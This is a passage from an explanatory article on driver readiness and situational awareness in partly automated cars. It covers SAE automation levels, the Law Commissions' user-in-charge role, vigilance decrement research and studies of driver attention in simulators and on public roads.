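# Driver readiness and situational awareness in cars that drive themselves under human supervision

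## What a person behind the wheel of an automated car may be asked to do

Many cars now on sale can hold their lane, keep their distance and slow for a queue while the person in the driving seat does almost nothing. That person's remaining duties depend on the system. Most systems require the person to watch the road the whole time and correct the car at once if it goes wrong. A few let the person look away, and even read, as long as they can drive again when signalled. Driver readiness is the ability to take back the driving in the time available. Taking the wheel is of little use without situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around the car.

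The subject's vocabulary comes largely from two sources. SAE International, an association of car, lorry and aerospace engineers, maintains the standard technical terms, and its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. Britain's two law reform bodies, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, worked out what such terms should mean for the people in the car. Their *Automated Vehicles* (2018) opened a long consultation, and their *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report to Parliament, ended it with recommendations for a new Act.

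### The driving task and its limits

The driving task (in full, the "dynamic driving task") has two parts. The first is steering, accelerating and braking. The second is watching the road and responding to it, which means detecting an object, recognising it as, say, a cyclist, and choosing and carrying out a response. The task does not include choosing the route or duties unrelated to the controls, such as insuring the car or seeing that children wear seat belts.

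An automated driving system is hardware and software that can both control the car and monitor the road, so a car that steers well but depends on a person to notice a cyclist does not have one.

The maker of every such system designs it for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. These conditions can be of any kind. The Law Commissions' examples were a place (Milton Keynes), a type of road, daylight, speeds under 60 km/h and the absence of snow.

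A 2018 paper describes a feature for driving in motorway queues that illustrates the remaining terms. The car edges forward at low speed while the person reads messages on its built-in screen. When the traffic speeds up, the car is about to leave its domain, so the screen goes blank and the system issues a transition demand, the signal that the person must take over within a set period. If nobody responds, the safest remaining option is a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

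That last term covers both a stop in the car's own lane and a longer manoeuvre that takes the car out of traffic. A gradual stop with the hazard lights flashing may be safe on some roads, but the Law Commissions pointed out in 2018 that it may be extremely dangerous on a level crossing or in the outside lane of a motorway.

### Four roles

A person in an automated car can have one of four roles. For the on-call person and the passenger, the table's entries on responsibility follow the scheme that the Law Commissions recommended in 2022. Other countries divide responsibility differently.

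| Role | Who watches the road | Who must act in an emergency | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driver | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| Supervising driver | The driver, while the car steers and controls its speed | The driver, at once, with or without a warning | The driver |
| Person on call to take over | The automated driving system | The system, until the period set by a transition demand runs out; after that, the person | The company that put the car forward for authorisation, until the same moment; after that, the person |
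| Passenger | The automated driving system | The system; an operator's staff respond to its alerts | The company that put the car forward, while a licensed operator oversees the trip |

A driver with lane-departure warnings or automatic emergency braking is still driving manually, because these systems act only briefly and SAE counts only automation that works "on a sustained basis".

A supervising driver also remains the driver in law, however little they have to do. One man on an English motorway moved into the passenger seat while his driver assistance system kept the car going at 40 miles per hour. According to the Law Commissions, he pleaded guilty in April 2018 to dangerous driving and received an 18-month driving ban and 100 hours of community service.

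The person employed to test a prototype, whom the industry calls a safety driver, is also a supervisor. Safety drivers have to follow the road as closely as any other supervising driver, because nobody has yet shown that the prototype is safe without a person watching it. This applies even if the prototype performs the whole driving task and its maker intends the finished product for passengers who never watch the road.

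A passenger needs no licence and no view of the road, and may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive at all.

A person can have several roles in one journey. They may drive manually to the motorway, be ready to take over if asked while a motorway feature drives, and then get out and let the empty car park itself. So the useful questions about a car are which feature is running and what it requires of the person at that moment.

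### Why the argument is about Levels 2 and 3

SAE's levels divide the work in the same way. At Level 0 the person does everything, and at Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 the car handles both while a person supervises. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system does all the driving in set conditions but may request that a person take over, and that person must respond. A Level 4 system also works in set conditions, but it can reach a minimal risk condition if nobody responds. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a human driver could. SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", though "driver assistance" is the more usual name in British discussion.

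A level number is a poor basis for a legal duty. The level records what the designer intended, and SAE itself accepts that no complete set of tests could verify it. The Law Commissions also found that people, including those who worked in the field, understood the levels quite differently.

The driver's role is fairly clear at the ends of the automation scale, where either the person or the system drives. In the middle, safety depends on a person who is not physically driving. At Level 2 that person must still watch the road, and people find it harder to monitor a task than to perform it. Several features may also run at once, each with its own limits, and together they can feel like a single self-driving system. But the lane-keeping function might be unable to steer around an emergency vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and the cruise control might misjudge the speed of a motorcycle. A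 supervising driver who is unaware of these limits won't know which situations to watch for.

Level 3 raises a different problem, because safety depends on a person who is not watching. SAE says this person need only be "receptive", so that they notice a transition demand as they would a fire alarm they had not been monitoring. The comparison is reasonable for failures that trigger an alarm, but SAE also expects the person to react to some that don't, such as a burst tyre, which they should feel through the movement of the car. The Law Commissions thought this expected too much, since even fully engaged drivers often handle a blow-out badly.

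Bryan Reimer, a human factors researcher at MIT, raised another problem with the Commissions early in their work. A Level 3 system has to detect that it needs help, alert the person and keep driving safely while that person gets ready. It is hard to see why a system that could do all this would be unable to stop safely on its own, and the Commissions concluded that systems with the first ability but not the second might be rare in practice.

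The Association of British Insurers wanted a simple rule requiring the person to watch at all times, as with driver assistance, if the car cannot stop safely by itself. The rule would be clear, but it would return the person to watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, a job that gets duller as the machine improves. The Law Commissions eventually stopped trying to draw a line between Levels 3 and 4, because some Level 3 systems can stop themselves in limited conditions and even a Level 4 system may manage only a stop in its lane after a rare, catastrophic failure.

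### Attention, awareness and readiness

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who had studied fighter pilots, gave the standard account of situational awareness in a 1995 paper. She divided it into three levels, unrelated to SAE's. The first is perception of the things around you, the second comprehension of what they mean together, and the third projection of what they will do next.

Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle lane of a British motorway. Half a mile back, a sign warned that the left-hand lane would close for roadworks. A lorry ahead in that lane is doing 90 km/h, and its right indicator has just started to flash. Another car is approaching fast from behind in the right-hand lane.

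Perception is noticing the sign, the lorry and its speed, the indicator, and the car in the mirror. Comprehension is understanding that the lorry's lane is about to end, so everyone in it, including the lorry driver, has to move over. Projection is predicting that in a few seconds the lorry will be in the middle lane, travelling 20 km/h slower than the car behind it, and that the lane to the right will be occupied. A driver who predicts this eases off now and doesn't need to brake hard later.

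Someone in the same seat who has been reading, and who looks up as the indicator starts, will see the lorry but not the sign, which is now half a mile behind them. They may think the lorry is merely overtaking, and they have no reason to expect the next three to follow it. In 2018 the Law Commissions listed what a person must take in when they resume driving at short notice: the traffic ahead and behind, the type of road, the speed limit, any vulnerable road users nearby, and hazards announced on signs that the car has already passed. A person can take in some of this at a glance, but for the rest they need to have followed the road for a while or to have enough time to piece it together.

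Attention means directing the eyes and mind at something, while awareness also requires understanding it. A driver can face the road for minutes while thinking about something else, or look straight at a lorry and miss what it is about to do. A camera can record where a driver's eyes point, but not whether the driver understands what is happening.

A ready person is awake, in position, fit to drive and able to regain situational awareness in the time available. They need not have that awareness yet, which is why a person on call may read. Someone who is awake but over the alcohol limit is not ready, and neither is someone who needs glasses to drive and has left them in the boot. A supervising driver must be continuously aware as well as ready, because there is no transition period when the car misses a hazard.

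### The user-in-charge is not a supervisor

The Law Commissions use the term "user-in-charge" for the person on call. This person must be able to take over from the system but has no duty to oversee it. "A user-in-charge is not a supervisor", the Commissions wrote in 2018. The name can mislead, as can the role itself, because the person sits where a driver would, within reach of the same controls, and must hold a licence and stay sober.

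The role of the user-in-charge has been compared with that of someone who accompanies a learner driver. In law, both must hold a licence, and neither is driving unless they take control. But the learner's companion is there to watch the road, while the user-in-charge may ignore it until a transition demand comes.

Under the 2022 report's definition, a self-driving feature must be able to drive safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. A feature that needs someone to watch it does not qualify, and the person in the seat is a driver. A person therefore cannot be a supervising driver and a user-in-charge at the same time.

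Neither document included a duty to watch, but the role changed in other ways between the two. In 2018 the Commissions limited it to Level 4 cars, which could stop safely by themselves, and did not want anyone to have to take over a moving car in a hurry. By 2022 they had dropped the link to any SAE level and accepted takeovers while the car was moving, provided that the signal was clear and left enough time to regain situational awareness.

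### Three views of what people can do

People disagree about these roles because they hold three different views of the person in the seat. The first is that people cannot be relied on to watch a car that drives well, even if the manual tells them to, and that no system should depend on it. The second is that people can watch well enough if the car checks on them and responds when their attention lapses. The third, which the Law Commissions took in 2022, is that people need not watch but must be ready to take over, and that the system must be safe until they do.

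Most of the disagreement between these three views can be tested against evidence. If drivers stay attentive through months of uneventful motorway driving, the pessimism about their ability to keep watching is misplaced. If their attention fades, it matters a great deal whether cameras and warnings prevent this or only keep their eyes pointing forward. Letting people stop watching but requiring them to be ready to take over is safe only if they can go from reading an email to understanding the traffic around them before the transition period ends. The Commissions declined to say how long that takes because they found no reliable evidence. Crashes are relevant to all three views because they show what people in the driver's seat were doing when they needed to intervene.

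## Why watching a car drive is harder than driving it

A person driving by hand constantly makes small corrections, and learns something from each about the road, the wind or the car. Once the car makes the corrections, the person has little to do except watch for an event that will probably not happen on this trip. Pessimists about human supervision argue that hardly anyone can keep this up, however conscientious they are. Much of their evidence comes from people watching laboratory displays, control panels and flight instruments, so their argument depends partly on how well those findings apply to driving.

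### The clock test

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, to study why radar operators seemed to miss more signals later in a shift. He built a laboratory version of their job. A volunteer sat alone in front of a plain dial whose pointer moved one small step each second. Now and then, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to report it. A double jump was easy to see for anyone expecting one. The longest sessions lasted two hours.

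Mackworth published the results in 1948. Accuracy had fallen by about 10% after half an hour, and it kept falling, more slowly, until the end of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many laboratories have since reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, reprints results from three of them. Watchers caught roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at first, and between 50% and 75% after 80 to 120 minutes. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of attention in partly automated cars, performance drops mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off, so an ordinary motorway trip is long enough for the decline to occur.

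Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break or a telephone call partway through reduced or eliminated it, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that a line in a car's manual telling the driver to stay alert may not help either. Feedback is mostly missing from a supervised car, because a driver who overlooks a hazard that the car then handles never finds out. Researchers have also found the decline in rats and jumping spiders, so it doesn't seem to be a matter of poor character.

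Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial plant operators, drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible", so an automatic alarm had to do it. The experiments don't quite support "impossible", because people still caught half or more of the signals at the end of a long watch. That record might be acceptable in a factory inspector, but a supervising driver with it would miss between a quarter and half of the times the car needed help.

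### Failing to notice and declining to act

A falling detection rate can mean that people have become worse at telling a fault from normal operation, or only that they have become more reluctant to call anything a fault. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits.

Suppose a supervising driver has to brake whenever the cruise control misjudges the car in front. Braking when the system has got it wrong is a hit. Braking when the system was coping perfectly well is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

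d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The z of 50% is 0, the z of 90% is about 1.28 and the z of 5% is about −1.64.

Suppose the driver begins the trip with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.93. An hour later, hits have fallen to 70%. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 2.17, and the driver has become worse at telling faults from normal driving. But hits could also fall to 70% for other reasons.

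| What has changed in the driver | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of the trip) | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Faults are harder to tell from normal driving | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| The driver wants more evidence before braking | 70% | 0.8% | 2.93 |
| The driver's mind is elsewhere 22% of the time | 70% | 3.9% | 2.29 |

A driver who only wants more evidence before braking has fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, so d′ doesn't change. The last row is a problem for researchers because this driver is as perceptive as ever while paying attention, but lapses in attention lower d′ and so look like a loss of sensitivity.

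Psychologists have argued for six decades about whether watchers become less able to see signals or more reluctant to report them. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that only the reluctance increased. The same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity did fall when people watched a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused. She later compared her clock with Norman Mackworth's, whose hand jumped, and found that sensitivity declined only on hers. His experiment, the most famous in the field, may therefore have recorded a growing reluctance to respond. However, a pooled analysis in 1995 found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions.

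In 2016 a group led by David Thomson pointed out a flaw in many of the newer tests. Their false-alarm rates are so close to zero that they cannot fall any further, so a watcher who becomes more cautious gets fewer hits but no fewer false alarms, and the formula counts this as lost sensitivity. Critics have disputed this objection. *The vigilance decrement* also covers later work that fitted more detailed curves to people's responses. One such study found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses, while a reanalysis of another large data set attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses instead.

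The remedy depends on whether drivers' attention lapses or they become more cautious about responding. If their attention lapses, a camera may at least catch those who look away. Greater caution is harder to correct because it may be a sensible adjustment. One explanation is that watchers start out expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare the signals are. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported this. A driver supervising a car that hardly ever errs would likewise learn to expect few errors.

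### Too little to do

Researchers distinguish active fatigue, the strain of a demanding task such as driving in heavy traffic or bad weather, from passive fatigue, which comes from a monotonous task that demands too little. Performance plotted against workload forms an upside-down U, dropping when the driver has either too much or too little to do. An underloaded driver tires because keeping attention on something dull also takes effort, and little happens on the road to reward it.

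The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited research by German insurers suggesting that people tire faster when they do not have to drive actively. If so, automation would make the person supervising it tired sooner, and therefore less able to supervise.

Boredom also makes the mind wander. People on a long, uneventful task start thinking about work or the weekend, which takes up attention they may suddenly need for the road. *Underload on the Road* treats this mind-wandering and passive fatigue as separate possible causes of the same failures. It also notes that most research on how underload harms drivers had dealt with manual driving. Conclusions about automated cars therefore rested partly on analogy until experimenters studied people in them.

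In 2002, the British ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested that a person's supply of attention shrinks to fit the demands of the task. The usual assumption was that the supply is fixed, so an easy task leaves a reserve for emergencies. On their account, a driver with almost nothing to do has little attention to call on. When that driver suddenly has to intervene, the event may demand more attention than is available, even if a manual driver would have coped with it.

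Young and Stanton tested the idea in a driving simulator where the car controlled its speed, its steering, both, or neither. In spare moments, drivers also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched. As automation took over more of the driving, drivers had more time for the figures but made fewer correct judgments per second spent looking at them.

The ratio is an indirect measure. It cannot show alone whether drivers have lost the capacity to hurry or are looking at the puzzle slowly because they have plenty of time. Still, the theory and the fatigue account predict different things. Passive fatigue builds up, so a fresh driver should supervise decently for the first few miles. If attention shrinks to fit the task, the trouble could begin soon after the car takes over, and taking a break would not solve it.

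### Acting and looking on

Driving by hand is a loop in which the driver turns the wheel, sees and feels what the car does, and adjusts. When the car drives itself, the driver watches the same events without causing them, and there is evidence that people understand events less well when they only watch them.

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that advised on the choice or, at the highest level of automation, made it. When the program failed and they had to decide alone, those who had relied on full automation took longer and had lower situational awareness. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as other participants but had a weaker grasp of what the facts meant, which is comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed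 this mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Participants who kept more of the decision for themselves lost less awareness. No one in the experiment was driving at highway speed, so the delays can't be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would need.

In 2019 Natasha Merat and colleagues proposed clearer definitions of "the loop" for driving research. A driver is *in* the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and *on* the loop when monitoring without controlling. A driver who has stopped monitoring is *out of* the loop, even if they are steering by hand while lost in thought. A supervising driver who does the job properly is on the loop. Pessimists doubt that a person can stay there for an hour, and the definitions don't settle that question. Endsley and Kiris's result is a second reason for doubt, because watching without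 controlling seems to weaken comprehension even in someone who is still paying attention.

Bainbridge had already described this problem among chemical plant operators. Experienced operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions. An operator who has to take over in a hurry has none of these and must act on very little information. Operators also lose practical skill when they don't use it. A skilled operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, whereas an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, and cannot be sure whether the swings in the process come from the fault or from their own handling. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so they require more skill than usual, even though the operator has had less practice.

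The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission cited research showing that how well pilots handle an aircraft depends on how much they have flown by hand recently, and that general experience and training do not make up for a lack of recent practice. Drivers are in some ways worse placed than pilots, because few are professionals and cars need evasive manoeuvres more often and with less time to spare. But most people who use driver assistance on motorways still drive themselves through town, which maintains some of their skill.

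Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. A controller that keeps correcting for a drift holds everything steady until it can correct no further, so the operator learns of the problem only when it is already beyond control. For example, a car might steer slightly left for several miles to compensate for a tyre losing air. A driver holding the wheel would feel the pull, but a supervisor with their hands in their lap would just see the car running straight. Bainbridge therefore thought automatic systems should "fail obviously".

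### How a good record breeds trust

People check a machine less as they come to trust it, a tendency that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called complacency in a 2010 review of the research. The longer a system works without a problem, the less often people check it, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission summarised it. Complacency has been a major factor in several aviation accidents since the 1980s. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found that it arose mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. A supervising driver with nothing else to do might therefore be less prone to complacency than one who is answering messages, but is also more likely to be bored.

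"Complacency" sounds like a moral failing. Some arithmetic suggests that it is closer to ordinary learning. Assume that a car's failures are independent of one another and happen on average once in every r miles. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then

P(no failures) = e^(−n/r)

Drivers learn to relax when they supervise a more reliable car, because they can go a long time without seeing it fail. If a car fails once in 1,000 miles on average, the chance of no failures in 3,000 miles, perhaps a few months' driving, is e^(−3), or 5%. Nearly every owner has therefore had at least one fright and knows why they are watching. If the car fails once in 10,000 miles, the chance is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so about three in four owners have seen nothing go wrong.

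Their inference would also be fair. Somebody who at first thought the two failure rates equally likely should be about 94% sure of having the better car after 3,000 miles without a failure. The mistake is to conclude that a car that rarely fails doesn't need watching, because one failure in 10,000 miles is still far too many if nobody catches it.

A more reliable system can be safer overall even if its drivers pay less attention. Improving from one failure every 1,000 miles to one every 10,000 removes nine failures out of ten. To cancel that gain, drivers would have to become ten times as likely to miss the failures that remain, which is possible. If they miss 5% of failures with the poorer system and 50% with the better one, both cars have one uncaught failure every 20,000 miles. But if they miss 20% with the better one, it has one uncaught failure every 50,000 miles. These figures are invented,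 and optimists and pessimists disagree partly about what the real ones are.

Real failures also cluster in heavy rain, at junctions with poor road markings and around unusual vehicles, so they are not independent. A commuter whose route includes one confusing slip road may be reminded every morning that the car needs watching, while a neighbour who turns off earlier never sees a fault and is unprepared for a first holiday trip. Some systems have also needed driver intervention much more often than either car in the example. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one vehicle that needed its driver to intervene every 150 to 250 miles. At one intervention every 200 miles, a driver would get about 15 reminders in 3,000 miles.

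### The case for abolishing the supervisor

Some people conclude that no car should depend on a human supervisor. Google reached this view after a trial in 2012, when it lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees from outside the project. These volunteers promised to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras in the car were recording them. Google later described one who, at 65 miles per hour, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. It also found that people who had stopped paying attention had trouble returning to the driving. The company gave up on cars that share the driving with a person and set out to build one that needs no human help.

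The episode is weak evidence. Google published anecdotes without saying how many volunteers behaved well or comparing them with manual drivers on the same commute, and it had a commercial interest in the kind of car it chose to build next. The cameras only recorded the volunteers, so the trial provides little evidence about cars that react when the driver looks away. It does show that a promise and the knowledge of being filmed did not keep every volunteer attentive, even though the volunteers had more reason than most customers to take the instructions seriously.

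Bainbridge gives a stronger argument for the same policy. She argues that the right response to a failure depends on how quickly it develops. A manual response is acceptable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. If failures develop within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Her example of a process that fails this quickly was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. The supervisor of a car drifting towards a barrier at motorway speed also has only seconds to respond.

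But a driver can do things that a reactor operator cannot. Braking is quick, familiar and often sufficient, and a driver can see a barrier coming without diagnosing the software. Until a car is safe without a supervisor, the alternative is manual driving, and manual drivers also lose attention. An American survey of 5,361 crashes between 2005 and 2007 attributed the critical reason to the driver in 95% of cases. Roughly half of those driver-related reasons involved readiness, broadly defined to include distraction, daydreaming, poor observation and sleep. Proof that supervisors miss things therefore does not settle whether supervised cars are worse than the cars they replace.

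### How much a road resembles a clock

The laboratory research supports the pessimists only if supervising a car is enough like watching Mackworth's clock. To check how close the resemblance was, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, reviewed the most-cited vigilance research of each decade since the 1940s and identified 18 features of the situations in which the decrement appears. The watcher typically works alone on a long, monotonous task. The signals are few, brief, unpredictable and hard to tell apart from frequent, similar-looking events, and nobody tells the watcher how well they are doing.

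Cabrall and colleagues then scored 69 tasks from 39 publications on vigilance and driving against the 18 features of a classic vigilance task. In 39 of the tasks, people looked for something that belongs to driving, such as a drift out of lane, and responded by driving. In the other 30, they did something artificial, like pressing a button when they heard a tone. The driving tasks had 36% of the features on average, compared with 64% for the artificial tasks, and no driving task had more than 12. The closest matches included a simulated night drive at a constant speed on an empty road, with random nudges out of lane, and a test in which Hong Kong taxi drivers sat in their parked taxis and braked for pedestrians on a laptop screen. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of treating driving as a classic vigilance task.

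Much of the gap comes from poor reporting. The original publications did not report 46% of the features for the driving tasks, compared with 13% for the artificial tasks. For four in five driving tasks, they gave no figure for how often a signal appeared, which is one of the most basic facts about a vigilance test. Of the features that were reported, driving tasks shared two-thirds and artificial tasks about three-quarters. That difference is fairly small, but nobody knows whether the missing features would change it.

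Most of the driving tasks also involved steering, whereas a supervising driver's situation is closer to the clock test. The car makes the frequent small corrections and leaves the driver the rare large ones, which come at unpredictable moments with little feedback in between. Cabrall and colleagues considered automated driving only briefly, through a 2013 simulator experiment in which drivers busy with another task had to take over when the car alerted them. They counted half of the classic features in it, and thought the overlap could reach about 83% with other features likely in real use, such as long inactivity and occasional false alarms. That estimate is a judgment about conceivable systems, not a measurement, and it applies to drivers who are on call to respond to an alert. Supervising a car that can fail silently should resemble the clock test at least as closely in one respect, because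 the driver must notice the failure without an alarm.

Supervising a car should be easier than watching Mackworth's clock in some ways. A broken-down lorry is large and stays in view for several seconds, while the clock hand's double jump was over at once. Scenery and other traffic provide some variety, and the driver can stop for a break, which restored performance in the laboratory. But Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what to look for, whereas researchers have no reliable way to specify in advance what a driver should attend to. This makes supervising a car harder, because the driver has to recognise kinds of fault that nobody has described to them.

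Training can make up for part of this. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that practice from one day to the next gave watchers more correct detections and fewer false ones. Broadbent explained that this pattern means the watchers had become more sensitive, because people who were merely keener to respond would have made more false detections too. A driver who has learned what lane-keeping errors look like and where they tend to happen should therefore start a journey more sensitive to them. That driver may still catch more errors after an hour than an untrained one, even if both decline at the same rate.

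Training can't keep a person's mind on the road, and it covers only the faults that somebody knows about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies, with practice on simulators. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automated systems, which need a human least often, might need the greatest investment in training. Car buyers were getting very little training. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported in 2018 that test drives with an instructor were the most effective way to teach people to use automated cars, but that manufacturers and dealers did not typically offer them.

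## Whether drivers lose attention in automated cars

Researchers have studied supervising drivers in simulators, on public roads and in cars that volunteers took home for weeks. Studies closer to everyday driving give less direct evidence of whether a driver would notice the automation failing. In a simulator, an experimenter can put a hazard on the road and record whether the driver notices it. Researchers can't stage a near-collision on a public motorway, so they measure things that should be related to attention, such as how fast a driver responds to a small signal, where the driver looks, or how long the driver holds a phone.

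### Hazards in a simulator

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had volunteers spend 40 minutes in a simulated self-driving car, watching for hazards that its automation might miss. The volunteers detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. They also found the task stressful and demanding.

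The same psychologists ran a follow-up with 60 drivers, most of them about 20 years old. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight country road in fog. It passed another car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds, depending on the version of the task. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one. Detection dropped after the first ten minutes and then roughly levelled off. Between the first ten minutes and the last, it fell by 6% in the easiest version and by 20% in the hardest, though the difference between those declines could be due to chance. In the hardest version, the cars came at the faster rate and on an unpredictable side. Participants became worse at telling the dangerous cars from the safe ones and more reluctant to press the button.

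DeLucia, of Rice University, suggested that people may grow complacent once they are used to a car that does the driving (Rice University, 2019). That explanation fits the follow-up poorly, because participants had to spot the badly stopped cars themselves from the start. They also did worse when they had more cars to check, which suggests that monitoring overtaxed them.

Each participant in the fast version judged 1,200 cars, one every two seconds, and saw each for about a third of a second. That is closer to Mackworth's clock than to motorway driving. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) set an easier task in *Mind the road*. Their 28 volunteers in Oldenburg, Germany, each made two hour-long simulated night drives. They watched while the car drove itself on one drive, and on the other they steered against gusts of wind while the simulator held the speed at 80 km/h. As before, they pressed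 a button for any car that jutted into the lane, but each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds.

Accuracy was about 99% on both drives, but the volunteers showed signs of tiring. Under automation, their eyelids drooped more than when they steered, and scalp electrodes recorded stronger alpha, beta and theta rhythms, which researchers link to mental fatigue and the effort of staying alert. These signs also grew during the hour of manual driving, and steering got worse, with the car's typical distance from the centre of its lane rising from 53 to 62 centimetres. The volunteers felt sleepier after either drive than before it, with no significant difference between the two.

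An earlier German experiment had a similar outcome. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on a six-lane motorway for 42.5 minutes and did a reaction-time task. Their reactions did not slow significantly, but their blinking and pupil size changed and their minds wandered more. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate slowing, so it is weak evidence that reactions do not slow.

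Both sets of results can be true, because a drowsy person may still respond to a signal that lasts long enough. If a driver stops paying attention for one second in every ten, a car that is visible for a third of a second will fall entirely within a lapse about 7% of the time. A car visible for 3.5 seconds will always outlast the lapse, although the driver may respond a little late. The eye and brain measures would show the same drowsiness in both cases. On a real road, a stationary lorry on a clear day resembles the long signal, and a brief swerve towards the wrong lane marking resembles the short one.

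Missed hazards among supervising drivers can be blamed on automation only if manual drivers do better on the same task. Scanlon and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Greenlee's group compared the two over 40 minutes. Both manual and supervising drivers caught fewer hazards as time passed, but only the supervising drivers became less able to tell hazards from harmless cars. Their false alarms also rose, whereas false alarms had fallen in the 2019 follow-up and stayed level in the original study. Supervising drivers missed more hazards over time in all three experiments, but the results differ on whether they became more cautious about responding.

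### Instrumented cars on public roads

In studies on real roads, researchers often give the driver a detection task. A small light or buzz comes on every few seconds, and the driver presses a button. Drivers respond more slowly when their attention is weak or already in use.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with each car's Level 2 system on. They measured drivers' response times on a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more over time under automation. It also differed between cars, with the slowest responses in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attributed the differences between cars to the design of the displays and controls, but the cars differed in many other ways.

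*On-road Assessment of Driver Workload and Awareness in Automated Vehicles* (Stapel, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Delft, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from slow responses. It compared manual and automated driving in a Tesla Model S on public roads. Detection performance was again worse under automation, for newcomers and experienced users alike. Stapel took this to mean that supervising uses more mental capacity than driving, leaving less for the detection task.

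Changes in response times over a drive help to separate the two explanations. If supervising is simply harder work, responses should be slow from the start, whereas if attention is fading, the gap in response times between automated and manual driving should widen, as Biondi and colleagues found. Both may happen on the same trip. Stapel also found that experienced users felt supervising was easier than driving, even though their detection task results indicated that it demanded more of them. Drivers who underestimate the work are likely to put too little effort into it.

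Brain recordings from real traffic give less clear results than those from the simulator. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* reports recordings from people who had never used Level 2 automation, made on two motorways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy, the other winding through mountains. The researchers recorded them before and after six to eight weeks of using the system. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, the physiological measures distinguished between driving conditions less well than the behavioural ones, and the two did not follow the same pattern. The Oldenburg volunteers had an hour of darkness with no scenery, which may be why their brain recordings differed so clearly.

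### Weeks of ordinary driving

People may behave differently once they have a car to themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent 29 people around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used video from 139 hours of motorway driving during these loans. Analysts coded it for phone use, operating the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming and reaching for objects.

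The Volvos received two software updates during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the percentage of driving time each group spent on these activities. Adaptive cruise control, in the third column, controls speed and following distance while the driver steers.

| Group and fortnight | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist | Hours driven with Pilot Assist |
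|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, second | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, first | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, second | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, first | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, second | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first did less besides driving under Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but by the end they did more. This is weak evidence of growing complacency because it rests on little driving, as the last column shows. In the second fortnight, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and spent about nine of those on other activities. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and the like, so a few long episodes could have produced the result. Group A's total time under Pilot Assist was only slightly longer, and its overall rise in other activities under Pilot Assist was not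 statistically significant.

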